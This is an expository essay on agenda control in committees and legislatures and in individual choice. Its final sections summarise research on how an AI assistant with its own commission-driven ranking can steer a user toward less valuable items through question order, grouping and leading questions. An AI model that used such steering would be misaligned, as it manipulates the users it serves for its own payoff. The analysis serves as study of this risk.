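Ali and colleagues show that if the set of options is finite and no one is indifferent between any two of them, the proposer does at least as well with several rounds and a known end as with one round, and at least as well with one round as with voting that can go on indefinitely. In the four-plan example, if y is the standing plan, she gets w with two rounds and x with one round, but is left with y if the voting can go on indefinitely.

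Which model fits depends on the decision. Next year's budget has to be settled by a certain date, while a program such as Social Security continues until someone changes it. Even an uncertain deadline may help the proposer if it becomes known in time, and three rounds' notice is enough when a group is dividing money by majority vote. Ali and colleagues suggest that a proposer may therefore want to create a deadline, by declaring a crisis or by tying the issue to one that has a deadline, such as raising the government's debt ceiling.

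### Vetoes and larger majorities

If each voter could veto any change, Ann could keep z, her favourite, by refusing everything. Requiring a larger majority without giving anyone a veto mostly slows the proposer down. In problems like the division of the $9, if a proposal needs q votes out of n, Ali and colleagues show that the proposer gets her favourite outcome within

n / (n − q)

rounds, rounded up. In each round she can take everything from the n − q voters whose support she doesn't need. With nine voters, she needs at most three rounds if five votes are enough to pass a proposal, five rounds if it takes seven votes, and nine if it takes eight.

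### Changing the proposer

Gersbach and Valkanova studied what happens when a different, randomly chosen member makes each proposal. The options are points on a line, and only the final winner takes effect.

Suppose the voters' ideal points are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the fallback is 1, and there are two rounds. The first proposer's ideal point is 0.8. If she were the only proposer, she could get 0.8. But with a second round, the next proposer may be on the other side of the median and could move the outcome from 0.8 to as far as 0.2. If her loss is the squared distance between the outcome and her ideal point, proposing 0.8 gives her an expected loss of 0.144. Proposing the median, 0.5, gives her a loss of only 0.09, because no later proposal can beat it. So she proposes the median, even though she cares only about her own preferences.

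Gersbach and Valkanova prove that two rounds are enough when the distribution of ideal points is sufficiently balanced, and that a few more are usually enough otherwise. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes another procedure that selects the Condorcet winner in one round if everyone knows the members' ideal points.

Both results require a Condorcet winner. When legislators are dividing money, changing the proposer may only change who has the power. Diermeier and Fong cite a model by Bernheim, Rangel and Rayo in which everyone knows the order of proposers and the last one gets nearly everything. In *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014), the first proposer takes the whole surplus if the legislators can rule out enough of the possible next proposers one round ahead. Choosing proposers at random therefore protects the other legislators only if they can't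 predict much about the draw.

### Keeping preferences private

Ali and colleagues assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. A chair who had Ann's and Carla's rankings wrong might make a proposal that fails. But uncertainty doesn't always protect a group. Evdokimov's *Monopoly agenda control with privately informed voters* (2024) shows this for a simpler process, in which the options lie on a line and voting ends as soon as the voters accept a proposal.

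Suppose a town is considering a new school, and the fallback is to spend nothing. If the council refuses the first proposal, the superintendent will conclude that the need is low and ask for $40 million, the most that would then pass. One council member has much better information than the others about how much the town needs the school. If the need is high, her ideal budget is $60 million and she likes $80 million exactly as much as $40 million, so she has no reason to hold out against a first proposal of $80 million.

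A stricter voting rule can lead to a larger budget. If the rules require more votes, the superintendent has to win over a more reluctant member, so his second proposal would be only $30 million. For the informed member, $30 million is no better than $90 million, so the superintendent can start by asking for $90 million.

If a proposal needs at least two votes and the members are all equally well informed, the superintendent may do as well as if he knew what they knew, provided their information is nearly perfect and nobody minds waiting. But Evdokimov's results describe the best equilibrium for the proposer, and the game has many others.

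### How people behave

Laboratory experiments have tested some related questions, but not the theorem on real-time agenda control itself. In *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, Fischbacher and Schudy had committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals, and in some committees the chair chose the order. Members traded votes in favour of the early proposals even when the chair had arranged the order to suit herself, and they did little to punish her for it, partly because chairs were more likely than other members to return support.

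In *Persistence of power*, Agranov, Cotton and Tergiman (2020) studied groups that repeatedly divided a budget. In one version, a proposer could stay in the role for as long as a majority supported her. In the other, the computer picked a new proposer at random each time. The standard theory, which assumes that people ignore what happened in earlier rounds, predicts the same divisions in both versions. But when proposers could keep the role, more than 90% of first proposers kept it for long stretches, usually by paying the same few supporters each time.

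These proposers didn't always use their position to exclude people. In 27% of cases the whole group shared the money equally, and in another 16% everyone got something but the shares were unequal. In the remaining 57%, only a bare majority got any money.

The participants rewarded and punished each other for past behavior, contrary to the standard assumption that people respond only to the current division. Diermeier and Fong make the same assumption, so their finding that voters protect each other is less certain in groups that meet repeatedly. In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, people's memories of earlier rounds mostly helped the proposer, because her supporters could rely on being paid again.

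## Committees that decide what reaches a vote

In the US Congress, a bill normally goes to a committee before the full chamber can vote on it, and many bills never leave it. In 1885 Woodrow Wilson, then a young scholar, called the committees "dim dungeons of silence".

A committee may bury a bill because it prefers the fallback. Denzau and Mackay, in *Gatekeeping and Monopoly Power of Committees* (1983), pointed out that even a committee that wants a change may do better by proposing nothing. Once a bill reaches the full chamber, other members can amend it into something the committee likes less than the fallback.

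### When the gate stays shut

Suppose a chamber's median member wants to spend $50 million on farm subsidies, the agriculture committee wants to spend $70 million, and existing law provides $85 million. Given any two amounts, the median member and the committee each prefer the one closer to their ideal.

Under an open rule, the members will amend any bill to $50 million. The committee's ideal point is $70 million, which is closer to the existing subsidy of $85 million than to $50 million, so the committee does not send a bill to the floor. Under a closed rule, it proposes $70 million, and the median member accepts because this is closer to $50 million than $85 million is. The right to amend therefore leaves the median member worse off, with a subsidy of $85 million instead of $70 million.

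The table shows the outcome for other fallbacks, in millions of dollars.

| Fallback | Open rule | Closed rule |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 70 |
| 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 60 | 60 (no bill) | 60 (no bill) |
| 85 | 85 (no bill) | 70 |
| 100 | 50 | 70 |

The median member does better under the closed rule only if the fallback is between $70 million and $90 million. A fallback between the two ideal points stays in place under either rule, as in the setter model. For any other fallback, the committee would send a bill to the floor even under the open rule, and the closed rule lets it get more of what it wants.

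Dahm and Glazer cite a 2010 estimate that the US House used a closed rule for half of its controversial floor business. In many parliamentary systems, the government can get the same effect by making a bill a question of confidence. Members of Italy's lower house proposed more than 150 amendments to the 1995 budget, but the prime minister called a confidence vote and the budget passed without them.

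### The last word

Congressional committees also seem powerful when the floor can amend their bills. The traditional explanation was that members defer to the agriculture committee on farming, for example, and expect the same courtesy for their own committees. Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, doubted that this was enough, since members often have good reasons to break such a bargain. They argued that committees get their power from an ex post veto, a second chance to reject a bill after the floor has amended it.

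In the farm example, a committee with this veto would accept anything from $55 million to $85 million. If the floor amended the bill to $50 million, the committee would reject it and the subsidy would stay at $85 million. The floor therefore amends the bill to $55 million. The committee is no worse off than if it had kept the bill from reaching the floor, and the median member gets close to what she wants.

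The veto can also protect the committee's own bill. Suppose Carla is the budget committee of the town council that is deciding how much to change spending on roads and parks. The table shows each member's distance from three budgets, and members prefer budgets with smaller distances.

| Budget (roads, parks) | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5), the fallback | 5.83 | 8.60 | 4.47 |
| (6, 5), Carla's bill | 7.81 | 6.40 | 4.12 |
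| (5, 1), an amendment | 5.10 | 5.10 | 8.00 |

Ann and Ben both prefer the amendment to Carla's bill. If Carla had no veto, they would pass it and she would regret proposing a bill. But a veto would let her reject the amended bill and restore the fallback, which she would do, and the fallback is Ben's worst outcome of the three. Ben therefore votes against the amendment to avoid the veto, although he appears to be deferring to the committee.

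Ann may still have a reason to propose the amendment, because she prefers the fallback to Carla's bill. If Ben can't explain to his constituents why he opposed a budget they would like, he may have to vote for it. If he does, Carla vetoes the result and Ann gets the fallback. Shepsle and Weingast call this a "killer amendment".

Shepsle and Weingast traced committees' veto power in Congress to the conference committee. The House and Senate have to pass a bill in identical form, and for most major bills in the 1980s a conference committee of members from both chambers negotiated the final text. Each chamber then voted on it under a closed rule. Shepsle and Weingast checked who negotiated these bills from 1981 to 1983. Leaving aside omnibus bills, they found only one occasion when someone from outside the appropriations committees helped negotiate an appropriations bill. On other legislation,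 outsiders made up less than 1% of House negotiators and about 1% of Senate negotiators.

Their theory also offers an explanation for why the discharge petition, which lets a majority of the House (218 members) take a bill away from a committee, is weak. The House had rarely used it, and the bills removed this way had almost never become law. A petition gets a bill past the committee the first time, but the same committee would handle it again in conference.

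### How firm the gate is

Keith Krehbiel disputed this account within months. In *Why are Congressional Committees Powerful?* (Krehbiel, Shepsle and Weingast, 1987), he argued that committees had never had a veto their chambers couldn't get around. Shepsle and Weingast defended their model in the same exchange.

Some details in Shepsle and Weingast's original article support Krehbiel. As many as three-quarters of public laws never went to conference. If a conference failed, the chambers could appoint new negotiators or go back to exchanging amendments, although Shepsle and Weingast thought the delay would often kill the bill. The Speaker of the House also chose committee members as negotiators largely by custom. The figures for 1981 to 1983 show that committees dominated conferences, but not what would have happened if a determined majority had tried to stop them.

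The initial power to block a bill is open to a similar challenge. Crombez, Groseclose and Krehbiel (2005), in *Gatekeeping*, surveyed governmental institutions and found that formal rules giving one actor an unconditional right to keep a bill from reaching a vote were "rare or nonexistent". They also asked why any group would adopt such a rule, since an ordinary veto can be better for everyone. In the farm example, gatekeeping leaves the subsidy at $85 million. A veto over the final bill leads to $55 million, which is just as good for the committee and much better for the median member.

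A committee without an absolute right to block bills can still block them if members have enough to lose by going around it. Jackman (2016) argues that discharge petitions harm both the members who use them and the party leaders those members defy. This may explain why moderate House Republicans and Democrats did not force a vote on the Senate's immigration bill, even though they stood to gain from one.

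How often this happens is hard to measure because most data cover only bills that reached a vote. Iowa, Nebraska and Wisconsin also record which organizations supported or opposed bills that never got that far. In *A Direct Test of Legislative Gatekeeping*, Thieme used these records to estimate where existing policy stood for both kinds of bill. The study found substantial gatekeeping, some of it along party lines and some not. Although few legislatures write an unconditional gatekeeping right into their rules, bills still get blocked as the theory predicts.

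### One issue at a time

Committees may also help to explain why legislatures don't cycle endlessly between policies. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) considered a group that votes on one dimension of a policy at a time. Each vote then has a median position, and together these positions give a stable outcome. Political scientists call this a structure-induced equilibrium, because the stability comes from the rules as well as from the members' preferences.

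The council members' ideal spending increases for roads and parks, in millions of dollars, were (0, 0) for Ann, (10, 0) for Ben and (5, 9) for Carla. Suppose one committee handles roads and another handles parks, and nobody may amend a roads bill to change spending on parks. The median preferred increase is $5 million for roads and zero for parks, so the outcome is (5, 0). No majority wants to change either figure on its own.

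A majority does want to change both. Ann and Carla prefer (4, 1), which moves $1 million from roads to parks. If any member could propose it, the cycle would start again. The separate jurisdictions prevent this by keeping such a package off the agenda.

The result depends on how the council divides the issues. Suppose one committee instead handles the total increase and the other handles the difference between the two budgets. The median total is $10 million and the median difference is zero, so the outcome is (5, 5). That outcome is just as stable, although Ann and Ben both prefer (5, 0). Whoever draws the committees' jurisdictions therefore has a form of agenda control, even if they never propose a bill.

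### Parties and chairs in Congress

Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority party controls which bills reach the House floor because it fills the offices that decide this, such as the Speakership, the committee chairs and the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of debate for each bill. In return, the people in these offices are expected not to push bills that would pass even though most of their own party opposes them.

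The U.S. House gave the majority much of its power over what reaches a vote in the 1890s. Until then, the minority could use procedural tactics to block business. Thomas Brackett Reed had said in 1880 that "the best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch". As Speaker in 1890, he got the House to adopt new rules aimed at ending those tactics. The House later dropped the rules, then adopted them again in 1894.

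To measure the effect, Cox and McCubbins examined final votes on House bills from 1877 to 1998. They judged whether each bill would move policy left or right by looking at which members supported it. The share of bills moving policy towards the majority party rose abruptly both times the House adopted Reed's rules. After the second adoption, the share was over 80% in a typical Congress.

The timing makes it likely that the rules caused much of the change. The 80% figure alone would be weaker evidence, since a majority party could also get its way by having more votes. The data also leave out the bills that leaders kept from a final vote, which are the bills gatekeeping theories are about.

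The majority's control seems weaker when it isn't sure of its own members. Jenkins, Monroe and Provins (2023), in *The best system is to have one party govern and the other party watch*, studied bills on which majority leaders had counted their members' votes in advance, a sign that they expected a close result. On these bills, the House more often adopted amendments that most of the majority party opposed. The minority may have been able to demand concessions because the leaders needed votes, but leaders may also count votes more often on bills that are contentious for other reasons.

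Within committees, power seems to belong mainly to the chair. From 2007 to 2010, senators on the Appropriations Committee obtained twice as much money in earmarks (funds for specific local projects) as other senators. But Berry and Fowler, in *The power of committee chairs*, found that senators who were about to join the committee were already getting just as much. They also compared the same members of Congress before and after they joined a committee, and found that, across almost all committees and federal spending, joining had little effect on how much their constituents received. Even a seat on the agriculture committee didn't bring a member's constituents more agricultural spending.

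Chairs of appropriations subcommittees were an exception, obtaining much more money in their subcommittee's area at the expense of its other members. In *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (2018), Berry and Fowler then looked at members' success in advancing their own bills, their campaign contributions, and their former staff's earnings as lobbyists. Here too, becoming a chair mattered much more than joining a committee. These results fit the theory of agenda control, since chairs can schedule or block hearings and direct most of the staff. But they don't show how much of a chair's influence comes from blocking bills and how much from proposing them.

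### Why a chamber might give up amendments

The majority of a chamber can change its own rules, yet it may accept rules that limit what it can do. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, argue that a chamber may gain by promising not to amend a committee's bills, because the committee then has more reason to study the issue and reveal what it learns.

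Suppose farmers will earn between $0 and $100 million from the market next year, with every amount equally likely. The chamber wants their total income, including subsidies, to be $100 million, while the committee wants it to be $110 million. The fallback is a subsidy of $50 million, which is also what the chamber would choose if it knew nothing more. The committee can pay for research that tells it exactly what farmers will earn. The chamber can see whether the committee has done the research, but not the result.

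Under an open rule, the chamber wants to learn the market income and set a subsidy that brings the total to $100 million. But if it believed whatever the committee reported, the committee would understate market income by $10 million to get the higher subsidy it wants. The chamber therefore can't trust a precise report.

At best, the chamber can learn from the committee's bill whether market income will be below or above $70 million. It sets a subsidy of $65 million if income will be below that level and $15 million if it will be above. The committee has no reason to lie. If market income is exactly $70 million, the two subsidies lead to incomes of $135 million and $85 million, which are equally far from the committee's target. If market income is lower, the committee prefers the larger subsidy, and if it is higher, the smaller one.

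Under a closed rule, the committee can act on what it knows. If farmers will earn $80 million, it proposes a subsidy of $30 million. The chamber can infer from the bill that total income will be $110 million. The chamber would prefer $100 million, but it accepts because rejecting the bill would leave the subsidy at $50 million and total income at $130 million.

The committee gets what it wants when market income is below $20 million or above $60 million. In between, its bill is less informative. It proposes $90 million for any market income between $20 million and $40 million, and the subsidy stays at $50 million when market income is between $40 million and $60 million.

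The table shows the chamber's expected loss for committees with different targets. The loss is the squared difference between farm income and the chamber's target of $100 million, with both measured in millions of dollars.

| Committee's target | No research | Research, open rule | Research, closed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 million | 833 | 159 | 32 |
| $110 million | 833 | 308 | 153 |
| $116 million | 833 | 464 | 474 |

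The closed rule hurts the chamber by making average farm income match the committee's target instead of the chamber's. But it also makes income more predictable. If the two targets are less than about $15.7 million apart, the predictability matters more, so the chamber prefers the closed rule even if the committee would do the research without it.

With a target of $116 million, the better rule for the chamber depends on the cost of research. If the committee would do the research under either rule, the open rule is slightly better. But the research is worth 871 to the committee under the closed rule and only 369 under the open rule, measured in the same units as the losses. If the cost is between these amounts, the committee will do the research only under the closed rule, so the chamber loses 474 under that rule and 833 under the open rule.

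Gilligan and Krehbiel conclude that the open rule is better, whatever research costs, once the targets are far enough apart. Their formulas put the cutoff at about $20 million, but this figure is uncertain because the formula for the closed rule is exact only up to about $17 million.

The argument also depends on the fallback. If the fallback were a subsidy of $30 million, the committee could propose $60 million under a closed rule without doing any research. The chamber would accept, because expected farm income would be $110 million instead of $80 million. A bad fallback gives the committee the same advantage as the proposer in the setter model, and the chamber gets no information in return.

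The chamber also has to keep its promise. Once the committee reveals that farmers will earn $80 million by proposing a $30 million subsidy, the chamber would like to cut the subsidy to $20 million. If the committee expected that cut, it would stop revealing what it knows. Gilligan and Krehbiel suggest that the House makes its promise more credible by leaving control over procedure to the Speaker, the Rules Committee and party leaders.

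They use this theory to explain why the House restricted amendments in the late nineteenth century, when Cox and McCubbins also see a party taking control. Members introduced 37,409 bills between 1871 and 1881 and 81,060 between 1891 and 1901, on increasingly technical subjects. With more to decide and less time to study it, the House had more to gain from informed committees. The two explanations are compatible because rules that encourage expertise can also help the majority party.

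More recent evidence suggests that expertise gives committees influence even without much procedural protection. For *Knowledge, Expertise, and Committee Power in the Contemporary Congress*, Curry interviewed congressional staff and studied every amendment offered on the House floor from 2005 to 2008. The traditional committee process had eroded by then, but committees could still use their specialized knowledge to influence colleagues and shape bills.

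A chamber can also get better information, without giving up any of its right to amend, by choosing committee members whose goals are closer to its own. In the farm example, replacing a committee that wants $116 million with one that wants $105 million reduces the chamber's loss from 464 to 159 under an open rule, provided both committees do the research.

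## From a group to one person

The roads department took the council from (5, 3) to (16, 4) by winning each vote with a different pair of members. A proposer who faces a single person can't switch between pairs in this way, so some of the earlier results no longer hold. How many fail depends on how consistent that person's preferences are.

### A consistent chooser

Suppose the chooser's preferences are complete, transitive and stable. Complete means that for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent. Transitive means that if she likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, she likes x at least as much as z. Stable means that her preferences don't change while she is deciding.

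If a person has transitive preferences and knows what she is accepting, nobody can lead her step by step to an option she likes less than the one she started with. She accepts a change only if she likes the new option at least as much as the one she has. After two changes, transitivity means she likes the third option at least as much as the first, and the same reasoning applies to every later change.

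Any of the three council members, deciding alone, would have stopped the roads department. Ben would have refused its first proposal, Carla the second and Ann the third.

The order of proposals doesn't matter to her either. If the bridge, the library and the pool all come up, her favourite wins whichever pair she considers first. Adapting the proposals along the way doesn't help the proposer much more. Ali and colleagues' result that an adaptive proposer gets the outcome she likes best doesn't hold here, because nothing beats a single person's favourite.

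The setter model also applies to one person, because its median voter already decides the outcome as a single person would. Suppose a homeowner would most like a $50,000 kitchen, and likes an $80,000 kitchen exactly as much as her old one. If the only builder in town makes her a single offer, he can sell her the $80,000 kitchen. Even though her preferences are consistent, she can't get the $50,000 kitchen if he never offers it.

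### Choosing by several criteria

The mathematician Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that circular preferences should arise when people judge options by many criteria. In his experiment, 62 college students chose between three imaginary marriage partners, two at a time.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | x | y | z |
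| Looks | y | z | x |
| Wealth | z | x | y |

Seventeen students chose x over y, y over z, and z over x. According to May, they picked whichever partner was better on two of the three criteria. The table has the same pattern as the council's rankings of the bridge, the library and the pool, with criteria in place of members. A matchmaker could therefore get these students to choose any of the three partners by introducing that one last.

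Random answers would also be circular a quarter of the time, so 17 out of 62 isn't remarkable in itself. But random circles would run in each direction about equally often, and all 17 students' circles ran the same way. The other 45 students gave consistent answers, even though May had designed the options to produce a circle.

Andreas Papandreou, an economist who later became prime minister of Greece, presented an experiment with more reassuring results at the same 1952 conference as May. He had 18 students choose repeatedly between packages of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert or one basketball game and three concerts. In 87% of 810 cases, he could not reject the hypothesis that their preferences were transitive. His results are compatible with May's because the packages differed in only two respects, and choosing whichever option is better on more criteria can't produce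 a circle when there are fewer than three criteria.

In *Making sense of intransitivity, incompleteness and discontinuity of preferences*, Nurmi argues that circular preferences can be reasonable. His example is a person who compares three universities on research, teaching and external impact, and considers these criteria about equally important. But her preferences are circular only if she ignores how much better one university is than another. If she scored each university on every criterion and added up the scores, her ranking would be transitive.

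### Circular preferences or changing ones?

People often answer differently when they make the same choice repeatedly, which makes circular preferences hard to identify. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who meets his adviser three times a week and always offers her a choice of two places. She picks whichever is closer to where she has just taught.

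| | Closest | Second | Furthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Alumni center | Library | Coffee shop |
| Wednesday | Library | Coffee shop | Alumni center |
| Friday | Coffee shop | Alumni center | Library |

Over many meetings, she chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. Her choices look circular, but on any given day her ranking is transitive.

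Changing preferences can't explain every pattern of choices. If another adviser prefers x to y 90% of the time and y to z 90% of the time, he must hold both preferences at once at least 80% of the time. If his preferences are always transitive, he will then choose x over z at least that often. If he does so only 70% of the time, changing preferences alone can't explain his choices. Regenwetter and colleagues applied this kind of test to data from more than 20 studies and found that many apparent violations of transitivity were consistent with preferences that varied but were always transitive.

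A proposer can still exploit preferences that vary from day to day. Suppose the first adviser has to settle on a permanent meeting place, judges each proposal by that day's distances, and has provisionally chosen the alumni center. The student proposes the coffee shop on a Friday, when it is closer than the alumni center, and a cafeteria the following Monday, when it is closer than the coffee shop. The adviser accepts both proposals and ends up with the cafeteria, which is further away than the alumni center on all three days.

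More recent work suggests that some people's preferences really are circular. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) uses decision times to distinguish circular preferences from mistakes. Close decisions take longer and produce more mistakes, so circles caused only by mistakes should usually include some slow choices. The paper infers that someone prefers x to y only if, for every time limit, they chose x at least as often as y among the decisions made within it.

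Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments, in which 60 and 30 people chose repeatedly between lotteries. They checked for circles in the sets of lotteries for which the method could establish every preference needed. On average, preferences were circular in 19% of these sets in one experiment and 14% in the other.

One participant's choices show how a proposer could use such a circle. He or she usually preferred a 38% chance of $425 to a 35% chance of $450, and a 41% chance of $400 to the 38% chance of $425. But he or she also usually preferred the $450 lottery to the $400 one. A proposer could start with the $450 lottery, offer the $425 lottery and then the $400 one, and stop there, leaving the participant with a lottery he or she liked less than the original. In the most common circles in the data, people likewise accepted a series of small trade-offs but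 rejected the combined change.

These experiments used lotteries chosen to test for circular preferences, so the rates may be lower in everyday decisions. In *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025), 76 people compared ways of dividing a budget into three parts. Only seven made any circular choices.

### When neither option is better

A person can also have no settled preference between two options. Nurmi notes that in 1962 the economist Robert Aumann developed a utility theory for such incomplete preferences.

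Suppose someone looking for a flat scores each one out of ten for size and location, but can't say how much size is worth in terms of location. She refuses any flat that is worse than her current choice on both criteria and accepts any other. An agent leads her through three flats:

| Flat | Size | Location | Why she accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 5 | Her starting point |
| Second | 6 | 2 | It is larger |
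| Third | 3 | 3 | The location is better |

The third flat is smaller than the first and in a worse location. She would have refused it if the agent had offered it straight away.

The problem is that she treats the lack of a preference between two flats as a reason to accept a swap. This lack of a preference isn't indifference, because if she were indifferent between the first and second flats, and between the second and third, transitivity would make her indifferent between the first and third, but she clearly prefers the first. Her preferences aren't circular either, since her definite preferences are all transitive.

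This lets the agent move far from the starting point in very few steps. From (5, 5), he could offer (6, 0) and then (0, 1), which is close to the worst flat possible. Moving the council that far from its starting plan would take several votes, with new allies for each.

She can protect herself by remembering the flats she has given up and refusing any that is worse than one of them on both criteria. This works like the parliamentary rule that puts the original plan into the final vote. She could also insist that each new flat be at least as good on both criteria, but then she would turn down a flat scoring (9, 4) that she might have been happy with. The fallback matters more under this stricter rule than it does for someone willing to make trade-offs.

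The way a proposer organizes a comparison can also decide the outcome, even when there are only two options. In another of Nurmi's examples, a voter compares candidates X and Y on three issues, using five criteria for each.

| | Foreign policy | Social policy | Education | Better on most issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant education | X | X | Y | X |
| Political experience | X | Y | X | X |
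| Negotiating skill | Y | X | X | X |
| Expertise | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Political network | Y | Y | Y | Y |
| Better on most criteria | Y | Y | Y | |

If she goes through the criteria one by one, X wins three of the five, but if she goes through the issues, Y wins all three. Nurmi concludes that she may have no preference between the candidates. An adviser who knew this could recommend either one by choosing whether to discuss criteria or issues, without hiding or misstating anything.

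### Adding an option nobody wants

Research on the decoy effect, also known as the attraction effect, suggests that a person's preference between two options sometimes depends on what else is on the menu, which wouldn't happen if the person chose consistently. Suppose a shopper is undecided between a good but expensive wine and a cheaper one of lower quality. The shop adds a third wine that is slightly worse than the good one and costs more. The third wine is clearly a poorer buy than the good one but harder to compare with the cheap one, and this may make the good wine more attractive.

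The attraction effect is hard to reproduce. Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, reported only 11 reliable effects in 91 attempts. The effect was much smaller when pictures or meaningful verbal descriptions distinguished the options. *The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (2025) still describes it as robust in choices based on value, but says results are inconsistent when people judge things by sight, with some studies finding the reverse.

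A decoy's usefulness also depends on how one measures its effect. *Where are the context effects?*, a meta-analysis of 23 papers with 29,538 observations, found a reliable effect on the split between the two original options but only a weak one on the target's share of all choices. Suppose 100 shoppers divide evenly between two wines. After the shop adds a decoy, 52 buy the target, 42 buy its rival and six buy the decoy. The target's share of sales of the two original wines has risen from 50% to about 55%, but the shop has sold only two more bottles of it.

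The largest real-world test found a small effect. In *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025) analysed 3.6 million wine purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British grocery chain. They compared sales within pairs of popular wines when the other wines available were, on average, worse and more expensive than one of the pair. These alternatives shifted preferences by roughly 1%. Frequent wine buyers showed little or no effect.

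Devine and colleagues inferred from sales records which wines were on the shelves, and they didn't assign decoys at random, so something else about the selection might explain part of the difference. They also cite a field experiment covering more than 140,000 searches on a flight-booking site, in which adding a decoy to the recommended itineraries generally didn't change which recommended flights people chose. So a proposer can't expect much from a decoy, and would usually gain more by leaving the rival option out.

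### An assistant that asks the questions

People often narrow down a long list in stages, for example by choosing a type of restaurant and then a particular restaurant. *Agendas and Consumer Choice* (Hauser, 1986) analyses how the order of these stages can affect one person's choice, and how a seller might use that order to promote a product. Whether the order matters depends on the rule the person uses to choose.

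*Controlling the Conversation* (Banchio, Liu and Perlroth, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI assistants. In the paper's model, an assistant helps a user choose from a fixed set of items and has its own ranking of them. The ranking might reflect commissions, or a goal such as showing people a wider range of sources.

At each step, the assistant splits the remaining items into groups. The user learns how much the items in each group are worth to her on average, but not what any single item is worth unless it is alone in its group. She picks the group with the highest average, with ties broken in the assistant's favor. The assistant then splits that group, and the process repeats until one item is left.

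The user always ends up with an item worth at least the average of the whole set. When the assistant splits a set into groups, at least one group's average must equal or exceed the set's. The user picks the group with the highest average, so the average never falls from one step to the next. The last group is a single item, so its average is that item's value.

An assistant that knows the user's values can get her to choose any item that meets this standard, with a single question: "This one, or something else?" Suppose there are n items with an average value of m, and the assistant offers one worth v. The others have an average of

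(nm − v) / (n − 1)

The user takes the item if v is at least this much. Multiplying both sides by n − 1 and adding v gives nv ≥ nm, or v ≥ m. So she accepts exactly the items worth at least the overall average.

Suppose five restaurants are worth 10, 6, 5, 2 and 2 to her, an average of 5. The table shows what happens if the assistant starts by offering one of them alone.

| Restaurant offered | Average of the other four | User's answer |
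|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.75 | Takes it |
| 6 | 4.75 | Takes it |
| 5 | 5 | Takes it (a tie) |
| 2 | 5.75 | Something else |

If the assistant offers the restaurant worth 6, she takes it and never sees the one worth 10.

An ordinary-sounding question can have the same effect. Suppose the restaurants worth 6 and 5 serve fish and the other three serve meat. If the assistant asks whether she would like meat or fish, she compares the averages, 4.67 for meat and 5.5 for fish, and chooses fish. Her answer is sensible, but it rules out the best restaurant, which serves meat.

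The overall average plays the same role here as the fallback in the setter model. The user never does worse than she would on average by picking at random, but the assistant can keep her from doing much better, or any better. Poor options therefore help the assistant. With only the restaurants worth 10 and 6, it could not get her to choose the 6. The three weaker ones make that possible by lowering the average of "something else".

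Banchio and colleagues show that the user never regrets choosing one group over another. By their definition, she would feel regret if a group she had passed over had an average at least as high as that of every group she sees next, and higher than that of at least one. This protects her only weakly. The user who took the restaurant worth 6 has no regrets because she knows only that the others averaged 4.75, so her satisfaction is weak evidence that the assistant served her well.

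### An assistant that has to guess

An assistant usually doesn't know exactly what the user wants. Suppose four of the five restaurants pay it a $100 commission and the fifth pays nothing. The user values the fifth at 8, one of the four that pay at 2, and the other three at 0, so the five average 2.

The assistant can earn a commission only by offering the restaurant worth 2 by itself in the first question. The other four also average 2, and the tie goes to the assistant, so she accepts. If the assistant first offers a restaurant worth 0, she refuses, and the average of those left rises to 2.5. The restaurant worth 2 is now below average, so no later question can lead her to it, and she ends up with the one worth 8.

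If the assistant always starts with the same restaurant, it may earn nothing, because the one worth 2 to her could be one of the others. If it picks one of the four at random, it has a 25% chance of being right and earns $25 on average. An all-knowing assistant would earn $100.

Banchio and colleagues prove that, with n items, an assistant that chooses its questions at random in the right way can always expect at least

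1 / (n − 1)

of what an all-knowing assistant would get, whatever the user's values are. No method can guarantee a larger share for every possible set of commissions. The best method offers one item at a time and is more likely to start with those that pay more. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the assistant will often do better, but it becomes weak as the list grows: 25% with five items and only 5% with 21.

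The assistant's ignorance helps the user in this example. She gets the restaurant worth 8 three times out of four, whereas an all-knowing assistant would always send her to the one worth 2.

In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares an assistant that follows a fixed order to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that a fully predictable algorithm is fragile, and that this matters for the debate about making algorithms transparent. But the theorem measures fragility by what the assistant loses. When the assistant's interests conflict with the user's, as in the restaurant example, the user may be better off if the assistant is predictable.

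The user also gains from being able to leave. Suppose she can cook a meal worth 7 to her, and leaves if no group averages at least 7. With the original values of 10, 6, 5, 2 and 2, she now leaves if the assistant offers the 6, so she gets 7 instead of 6 but still misses the 10. Banchio and colleagues show that an assistant that doesn't know how good her alternative is should never hide an item completely, and should sometimes show a list instead of a single suggestion. If she has no alternative and doesn't know that other items exist, the assistant can just show her the item it prefers.

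### Does the user have to be short-sighted?

These results assume that the user judges a group by its average and doesn't think about what the assistant will ask next. If she instead judges each group by its best item, as the council members did, she always picks the group containing the restaurant worth 10. She then ends up with her favourite however the assistant splits the set. Grouping could change the council's decision because its members had different favourites, but it can't change the decision of one consistent person who uses this rule.

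To use it, she has to know what the groups contain and expect to be able to reach the best item later. An assistant with other goals may prevent her from reaching it. If she turns down the restaurant worth 6 in the hope of something better, the assistant can offer the one worth 5 next. The remaining three average 4.67, so if she goes back to comparing averages, she takes the 5 and ends up worse off than if she had accepted the 6.

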